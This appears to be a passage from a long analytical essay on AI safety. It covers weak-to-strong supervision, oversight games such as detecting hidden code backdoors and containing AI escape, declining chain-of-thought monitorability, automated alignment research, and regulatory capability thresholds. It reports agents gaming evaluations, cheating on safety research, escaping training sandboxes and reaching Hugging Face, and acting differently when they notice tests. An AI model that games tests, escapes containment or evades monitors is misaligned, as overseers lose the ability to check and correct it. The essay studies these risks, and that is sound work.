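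The remaining difference in safety can also be large even when the percentage recovered is high. Suppose a supervisor is wrong 1% of the time and the student could at best be wrong 0.1% of the time. Recovering 80% of that gap leaves the student wrong 0.28% of the time, nearly three times its best possible error rate.

Burns and colleagues also point out ways their set-up was easier than the real problem. The large models were trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, so their training data already demonstrated the skill the researchers were trying to draw out, but it wouldn't demonstrate superhuman skill. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people would say, and might learn to give the answer a person would give even when they could give a better one. The experiment doesn't cover deliberate deception either, since the large models had no evident incentive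 to withhold better answers.

Later theory supports the finding that the supervisor's quality matters a great deal. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how well the student can do. Under these limits, the supervisor must be accurate on new examples, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and the student must stop training before it learns the supervisor's errors.

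In April 2026, Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as a test of whether models could help align themselves. A critical blog post, Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026), reports that nine agents worked for five days at a total cost of $18,000, scored 97% against human researchers' 23%, and tried to game the evaluation in four ways. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents cheated in ways it hadn't anticipated, and concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing tests on which agents can improve their scores without overfitting.

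The agents found better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one. If the methods work elsewhere, this is a striking advance on the 2023 results. But the agents were improving a score that can't be calculated without the right answers, so they found these methods in cases where somebody could check the result.

### Oversight across a wider gap

A model that is trying to fool its supervisor is harder to oversee than one that is only learning from a poor supervisor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which an overseer tried to catch or contain an opponent. They rated the models with Elo, the system used in chess to predict who will win, and estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher in general ability. In chess, a player with that advantage is expected to score about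 ten points in every eleven games.

| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but it is the least impressive result because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues expect the success rates to fall further as the opponent gets stronger.

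These estimates already include help from intermediate models. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, as in the chess chain. Small steps make each model easier to oversee, but every step has to succeed. If five independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

The games are too artificial for the percentages to serve as forecasts. The researchers instructed the models to deceive, and playing out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a human programmer. Overseers in real companies can also use tools and access that the games left out.

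The general pattern is more credible than the exact rates. If a developer finds that today's monitor catches 95% of sabotage by a model of similar ability, that figure is weak evidence of how much sabotage it would catch from a much stronger model. The developer could use models it already has to repeat the test with progressively weaker monitors and measure how quickly the catch rate drops as the capability gap widens.

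### Reading a model's reasoning

Monitoring a model's reasoning is the best current test of whether a safety method carries over, because developers have relied on it for several generations of models and have measured how monitorability changed. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor can read these steps to check work that is too difficult to judge by its result. The owner of the plumbing firm may not understand her assistant's tax plan, but she would understand a note in its reasoning that the plan must be hidden from the tax office.

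OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final answers. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

Nobody designed the chain of thought to be a lasting safety feature, and researchers warned early that it might not last. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* recalls a mid-2025 paper, co-written by Pachocki, that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, says that changes in training methods or data, or simply larger systems, might weaken it. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described an encouraging study in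 which most models usually failed to follow instructions about how to word their reasoning.

Six months later OpenAI released Astra. Its system card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. For answers of most lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, notes that the decline also appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and predicts that within a year monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job it does now.

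OpenAI is less pessimistic because its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to try. But the company takes the trend seriously and says it needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning.

Changes in architecture, as well as greater capability, may make a model's reasoning harder to follow. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes alarm among safety experts over looped Transformers, a design that runs information through the same layers of the network several times. A model built this way can do more of its work before it writes anything down. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work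 on an industry standard.

If the design did contribute, a developer could lose a safety method by making a model more efficient, even if the model were no more capable. Whether early work on reading the chain of thought still applies to later models would then depend partly on decisions by engineers who may not be thinking about safety. A company could prevent the loss by keeping a readable design and accepting lower efficiency, an option it doesn't have when capability itself is the problem.

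So far, monitoring has kept working. OpenAI has added probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and AI reviewers that read its reasoning and tool use. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July break-in through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. That test was fairly easy, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the system. The September escape from a training sandbox is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started looking at the alert three minutes later.

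Even so, neither successful alerts nor the drop in Astra's flags can show how much a monitor misses. This matters because much of the other evidence about a model's behaviour depends on monitors noticing what it does. It also helps explain why OpenAI wants monitorability to determine when developers may pass the first of the capability limits it proposed in November. OpenAI's own reason, according to NDTV Profit, is that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Altman expects monitorability and alignment to be the limits on progress in the near term.

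Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of the progress that would allow developers to pass a limit. Neither the post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions any other developer agreeing to such limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

A company could pass by rewarding innocent-looking reasoning, which OpenAI's training guidelines are meant to prevent. Apollo Research's assessment may help detect this. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will check, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from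 its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

The history of monitorability is partly encouraging for researchers trying to learn from weak systems. They studied monitoring while it worked well, predicted that it might fail, and built the measurements that later showed it getting worse. But their tests of earlier models poorly predicted how well it would work on Astra, so developers have to repeat the tests for each new model and each major design change.

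### Stronger models as safety researchers

Greater capability can also help with safety. Christiano hoped that AI would speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides some evidence that it can. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its restrictions).

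Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining the method before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

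The score measured how much of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. It was averaged over several tests in a way that penalised neglecting any of them. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

All ten failures became less common. The best methods closed 96% of the distance to zero for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks, but only 39% for hiding uncertainty and 26% for flattery. With a 26% reduction, a model that had given in to a user's mistaken belief 40% of the time would still do so about 30% of the time.

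The improvements also showed up on a test the agents had never seen, and in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is direct evidence that a safety method can carry over, although the increase in size is small compared with the range of models Burns and colleagues used.

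Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to suggest methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports deception results of 85% for the agents and 20% for the people. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results.

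The people, however, never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not revise them, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods on each failure. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of cheap trial and error than for the quality of the agents' ideas. Chen and colleagues treat it mainly as support for dividing the work so that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 at $4 an hour each, excluding the computers that trained the models, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

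The study's main limitation is that a very capable model repaired models with only a few billion parameters, which is the reverse of supervising a stronger system. The capable model also had a benchmark that showed whether each repair had worked. In a small additional experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored close to the released one on the ten failures, which suggests that the approach isn't restricted to tiny models. However, the approach still covers only failures that somebody already knows how to measure.

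Agents can also cheat at safety research. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4% for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others had made training data that imitated the test. That rate seems manageable when a monitor can check the code against written rules, but it would be more worrying in research where nobody is sure what a good answer looks like.

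*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that when AI agents do alignment research, their mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, because training removes the ones they do catch. The mistakes may not resemble human ones, and some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't evaluate. Agents that share weights and training are also likely to make the same errors.

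Shared errors matter because safety assessments combine many results. Suppose an assessment relies on three studies, each with a one-in-ten chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. If the same model carried out all three studies and made the same mistake each time, they could all miss it one time in ten. A developer who assumed independence could therefore underestimate the chance of missing the flaw by a factor of 100, even if each study was as reliable as claimed.

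Even honest automated research can be hard for people to follow. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of proposed code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. The models also tended to optimize the score and miss the purpose of the task, which is a problem when the score only approximates what the researchers want to know.

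These objections are strongest for unsupervised work on open-ended questions. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that automated researchers can do a huge amount of experimental work on evaluation methods, such as testing ways to oversee models or detect scheming. If the essay is right, developers could use agents now to find out which oversight methods fail first as the gap widens, and leave people to judge whether those tests measure the right thing.

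AI may not speed up safety research enough to keep pace with capabilities. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts that this help will match the possible acceleration in basic training, where he thinks a rapid series of advances could come as early as 2027. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse. Capability research has an advantage because an agent can immediately check whether a model predicts text better, while checking whether a model has become safer may require a test that nobody has designed yet.

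## What should trigger a stricter requirement, and whether it can be detected in time

Monitoring worked well on several generations of models but less well on Astra, so developers need some signal that their existing safeguards are about to become inadequate. A useful signal would be hard to dismiss and would arrive early enough for developers to act before the danger does.

Ideally, the level of risk itself would trigger a stricter requirement. Aviation regulators can set limits on risk because they have decades of data on failures they understand. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, explains that AI developers have no such data and may face failures nobody has seen before, so they have to use something they can measure instead of the risk itself.

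| Trigger | What it measures | When people can know it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations spent on training | Before training starts | Misses efficient models and later improvements |
| Company size | Revenue | At the end of the year | Misses small developers with dangerous models |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Skill in a named area | During or after training | Misses skills that testers didn't look for or couldn't bring out |
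| Prediction loss | How badly a model predicts text | During training | Misses gains made after the initial training |
| Authority in use | What people let a system do | When they grant access | Needs someone to keep track of the access |

Most company frameworks rely on capability tests to decide when stricter requirements apply. The Frontier Model Forum regards these tests as a compromise because they are more closely tied to the hazard than compute is and easier to measure than risk. Legislators have mostly chosen compute and revenue, which an outsider can check without testing the model.

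### Compute and revenue in law

A developer can estimate how much computing a training run will need before starting it. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations.

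That is just under the threshold in the EU AI Act. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

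Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also document and report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer does later. Every developer above that threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Any of these developers that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must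 also publish and follow a safety framework. It must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

As of December 2026, the EU duties and the California law are both in force. The EU duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar thresholds and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

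Under these laws, crossing the threshold means more testing, reporting and disclosure, but developers don't have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. A crude trigger suits these requirements because a false alarm does fairly little harm.

Compute is a crude trigger because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of initial training if OpenAI had followed its earlier pattern. But the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to improve a model. A rule that tied strictness to training compute would have been looser for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

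This problem affects a single low compute threshold less, since a leading model will probably exceed it anyway. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) recommends using compute only as a floor, so that a large training run can put a model under stricter rules but a small one can't exempt it. This approach still misses small models that nobody examines because they never reached the threshold.

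Revenue indicates whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and a safety team. That is reasonable to consider before imposing paperwork, but a pathogen recipe is just as dangerous when it comes from a start-up. California's test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028, though it would have to report incidents in the meantime.

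### A limit based on prediction

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a trigger based on what training achieves instead of the resources it uses. He argues that modern AI comes mostly from training very large models to predict data, and that later techniques such as reinforcement learning draw out abilities the model already has. If he is right, how well a model predicts data should be the best early sign of what it will be able to do.

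OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing between:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this cross-entropy loss, or just loss. The earlier example with a perplexity of 8 has a log-perplexity of about 2.08. A perfect predictor would score 0.

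Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a set of text it keeps out of training. The two middle columns below convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
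| about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities |

In the third column, only about ten percentage points separate the original ChatGPT from models that can answer long-standing mathematical questions. Pachocki stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. He also doesn't know which abilities will come next, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. So the measure might indicate that new abilities are coming, but not which ones to prepare for.

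The trigger for a stricter requirement may come soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

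The new rate may not last, though. In the LessWrong forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the jump to delayed work arriving all at once. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research and used the computing power it had accumulated. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI similarly credits the jump mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. A backlog can be used up only once, so anyone who sets a limit by extending the 2026 trend might expect the danger too early.

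Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. He also wants shared rules in place by the time anyone first uses models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, covering how to evaluate those models, attack their safety cases and disclose the results. One attraction of the measure is that it doesn't depend on whether people or AI systems did the research.

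OpenAI's chief scientist didn't propose 0.70 as the limit. PYMNTS reports that he set no first limit and no date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he also didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. As an if-then commitment, his proposal lacks both the number that would trigger a safeguard and the safeguard itself. Its main result so far is the published data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) urges other companies to publish matching data, even if their scores aren't comparable at first, because the trend within one company's models is already informative.

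### Comparing scores and gaming them

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of the score, which Mint's *Explained* quotes in full. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses advances made outside the initial training. Nobody knows the lowest possible score.

Some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so no model can reach an error of 0, and the lowest possible error is unknown. If this floor were 0.60 on OpenAI's data, improving from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while improving from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Equal steps on the scale might therefore mean larger and larger steps in ability, in which case each limit in an evenly spaced series would protect people less than the one before.

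Companies' scores are hard to compare even when they test on the same text. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 130 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80, for a total of 104. A rival model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 180 tokens would score 104 ÷ 180, or 0.58, which is well past the 0.68 to 0.70 range.

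Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that such adjustments were easy. Davidmanheim thought a good-faith proposal shouldn't have left rivals to explain why the rule needed adjusting. OpenAI's own trend may also be affected, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions this concern, along with the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI concedes the test set is small.

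According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low log-perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. For example, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 49% and some wrong token 51% would have a log-perplexity of 0.71, even though its first choice is always wrong. A model that gives the right token 90% nine times out of ten, and 0.1% the other time, would have a worse score of 0.79, even though its first choice is right 90% of the time, because the measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Real models aren't nearly this lopsided, so the example doesn't refute the general trend, but it does mean that a small difference between two models' scores may not indicate which is more capable.

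A developer could also cheat by deliberately worsening its model's perplexity. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that this would be easy to do while barely affecting the abilities anyone cares about. In an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any test text containing a Z, however capable it was otherwise. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be even easier to game, at least for a developer that wasn't deliberately sabotaging its own score. An auditor with access to the training process would probably notice a missing letter, but subtler tricks might take longer to find.

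### Gains after the initial training

Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning has greatly increased what models can do without improving their perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that in OpenAI's own figures, prediction scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have detected this progress.

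In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how large these later gains are. He fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its log-perplexity after initial training. He adjusted the log-perplexities for how each model splits text so that they could be compared.

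At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress that perplexity doesn't capture was about 52% as fast as overall progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Results were similar for perplexity measured on code, web pages or other text, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI had used only its own code.

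If this carries over to the leading companies, and Ivanov isn't sure it does, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. A developer under a cap would put its money into whatever the cap didn't cover, so later gains might speed up. He adds that halving the speed could still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount of slowing.

In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would give the same benefit as techniques applied after training, such as better prompting, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

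This result is also a problem for the legal thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations is at half the EU's threshold. After a fivefold gain, it would perform like a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, but using 1% more compute for fine-tuning would raise its official total to only 5.05 × 10^24. California counts later training, but that hardly helps when the later training uses so little compute.

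Stein-Perlman's broader objection to any limit on finished models is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in place. The first model trained after it was lifted, or trained by someone who had stolen the methods, could then be a large jump in capability. He prefers capping the computing power companies may use, or making them wait before deploying a model. Davidmanheim would start with a complete stop to training until there are agreed rules.

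### Authority as a trigger

The triggers discussed so far describe a model or its maker. Toh and Jain add a trigger based on how much a system may do by itself, rated on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Answers direct prompts |
| 1 | Uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming |
| 2 | Carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints |
| 3 | Works for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions |
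| 4 | Can acquire resources, create further agents or change its own deployment |

The plumbing firm's assistant is at level 0 while it drafts invoices. The same model is at level 3 when it has the bank login and standing permission to pay suppliers. Toh and Jain would move a system at level 3 or 4 towards their strictest tier, even if its capability alone would put it in the middle one, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single error. They also raise the tier for systems used in fields such as critical infrastructure and finance. They assign each system the highest tier that any of their measures indicates.

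Access has the best timing of these triggers because someone has to grant it before the system can misuse it. A firm can check its safeguards at that moment without forecasting anything. This trigger would also apply to the valve controller and the Therac-25, which would fall below any compute threshold. The EU AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as managing critical infrastructure, work partly this way, but their main duties don't yet apply in December 2026.

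A trigger based on authority is hard to monitor because thousands of customers decide what authority to give a model, and any of them can change it in an afternoon. A developer that hosts its model can see which tools customers connect, but not after they download the weights. A system can also gain access by accident. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no route to the internet in July, so a form listing their permissions would have put them at a low level until they got out. For strong models, the trigger therefore has to count what a system could reach if its restrictions failed, which again depends on its capability.

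### Whether tests give warning

Tests for dangerous skills are the only one of these triggers that directly measures the abilities people fear. Their weakness is that they show only what a model can do when it is tested, and only in the areas someone thought to examine.

OpenAI's experience with mathematics shows how a capability can increase with little warning. The company had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year, Free Press Journal reports. After an upgrade to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another. A count of solved problems would have shown little change and then a large increase. A test that gives credit for partial progress should give more warning, if its designers know what partial progress looks like.

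A test can also quickly become too easy to be useful. According to Pachocki, the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had mostly reached their ceiling by GPT-4. Suppose a new benchmark has tasks that take a skilled person between one and eight hours. That range covers three doublings in task length, so at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the benchmark would go from too hard to too easy in about 11 months. Designing and checking a replacement could take much of that time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one way of scoring the model gave a task length beyond the test's reliable range.

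Saturation matters most for tests that developers use to rule out danger. A low score on a cheap quiz about laboratory work is good evidence that a model can't help build a weapon, but a perfect score doesn't show that it can. Once every new model passes the quiz, the developer has to either run slow, expensive trials with people or assume that the model can help.

Test results also become outdated when somebody modifies the model. Toh and Jain cite earlier research in which people removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. The original developer's tests are weak evidence of what such a copy can do, and nobody is required to test it again. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore test what the model can do after a determined outsider has modified it.

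Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes a different kind of error. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that believing they were being tested made models act covertly less often.

If a model never misbehaves when it notices a test, then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − a),

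where a is the share of tests it notices. With a true rate of 10%, the measured rate falls from 9.8% when a is 2% to 7.9% when a is 20.6%. That looks like an improvement of almost a fifth, although nothing has improved. If the model noticed 95% of tests, its measured rate would be 0.5%. A tester who knew a could correct for it, but the usual way to estimate a is to count how often the model mentions the test in its visible reasoning, and a model can notice something without writing it down.

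By early 2026 this had started to limit what testers could conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes preliminary testing by Apollo Research. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but it saw so much stated awareness of being tested that it didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. AISI had a similar reservation about Astra's behaviour in its simulations. Pachocki expects awareness of both evaluation and training to increase further as models approach the 0.68 to 0.70 range. That would make behavioural tests less informative at about the time developers most need them.

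This problem affects capability tests less than behavioural ones, because a model usually has no reason to hide a skill, and developers can train it specifically to do its best. It probably affects prediction loss least, because developers measure the loss by comparing the model's predictions with existing text, before training the model to act as an assistant or agent. This is an advantage of Pachocki's measure, even if it is too narrow to use alone.

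### Acting without being sure

Faced with tests like these, companies have started to apply stricter safeguards before they have proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed one, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex and then Astra. Astra's classification was confirmed after 25 days. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, it would have spent those days training and internally testing a model that could break into well-protected systems, without the stricter safeguards in place.

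The case for acting early is a matter of arithmetic. If unnecessary safeguards would cost C, and going without necessary ones would cost L on average, then it is worth applying them whenever

chance that the model is over the threshold > C ÷ L.

If safeguards cost $50 million and a dangerous model would be expected to cause $10 billion in damage without them, a 0.5% chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify them. "We can't rule it out" is therefore a sensible standard for the worst dangers but not for small harms. A company that pays the full cost of the safeguards but bears only a little of the damage will want much stronger evidence than the public would.

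A safety margin turns this reasoning into a fixed rule. The developer sets the trigger below the dangerous level to allow for errors in the test. Suppose a test estimates a model's capability to within a factor of two about two-thirds of the time, and is as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. Lowering the trigger to about a third of the dangerous level has the following effect.

| Model's true capability, compared with the dangerous level | Chance of an alarm with no margin | Chance of an alarm with the margin |
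|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 0.1% | 9% |
| One quarter | 2% | 36% |
| One half | 16% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 95% |

With no margin, the test misses half of the models that have just become dangerous. The margin reduces that to one in 20, but the test then also flags more than a third of models with only a quarter of the dangerous capability.

The margin has to cover errors in the test, the model's improvement between tests, and the better ways people will find to use it after its release. If developers test every 3.6 months, need another 3.6 months to install new safeguards, and capability doubles every 3.6 months, then capability can grow fourfold before the safeguards are ready. With a further factor of three for techniques discovered after release, the trigger has to be at one twelfth of the dangerous level, before adding anything for errors in the test. At the average rate of progress,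 a developer would reach that trigger about 13 months before the dangerous level.

Faster progress requires a bigger margin for the same preparation time. With a doubling time of 7.2 months, the allowance would be twofold instead of fourfold. A developer that can install its safeguards in a week instead of several months can also set its trigger closer to the dangerous capability level, so preparing safeguards in advance reduces false alarms later.

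Using several triggers together reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model but increases false alarms. Under Toh and Jain's rule that the strictest indicator decides, a dangerous model avoids the stricter requirement only if every measure misses it. If four independent measures each gave a false alarm for 10% of harmless models, 34% of harmless models would set off at least one.

False alarms keep useful tools from honest people, and after too many of them people start ignoring alarms. A developer can limit this harm by first responding to an early alarm with tighter isolation and slower, better tests, then halting training or restricting release only if those tests don't rule out the danger. This works as long as the isolation holds during the tests.

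## How capability gains changed priorities in 2025 and 2026

A warning sign is useful only if the developer that sees it is willing to act. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a smaller rival called Safe Superintelligence, expected that willingness to grow. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI's mistakes still kept it from feeling powerful. He expected that to change at some point, and thought all AI companies would then become "much more paranoid" and approach safety very differently.

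Sutskever thought people were relaxed because they were looking at the AI of the day and struggled to imagine what would follow. He also predicted that governments and the public would want action, and that fierce competitors would start working together on safety, as OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to do on a small scale.

The prediction is hard to test because nobody can say when AI starts to "feel powerful". If companies stayed careless, he could always reply that it didn't feel powerful enough yet. But by September 2026 OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which seems powerful enough for a test. Promises are easy to make, so the best evidence that companies took more care is what they gave up to do so, such as time, staff, computing power or sales.

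### Before the summer of 2026

For about two years, OpenAI's actions went against the prediction. The company had pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never kept the pledge and that executives turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated to Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by August 2024.

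By April 2026, OpenAI had disbanded several safety teams. In a New Yorker profile that month, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Sam Altman explained the departures of safety staff by saying that his "vibes" didn't fit with traditional AI safety. OpenAI's models had improved greatly since 2024, and in February 2026 the company had treated one as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

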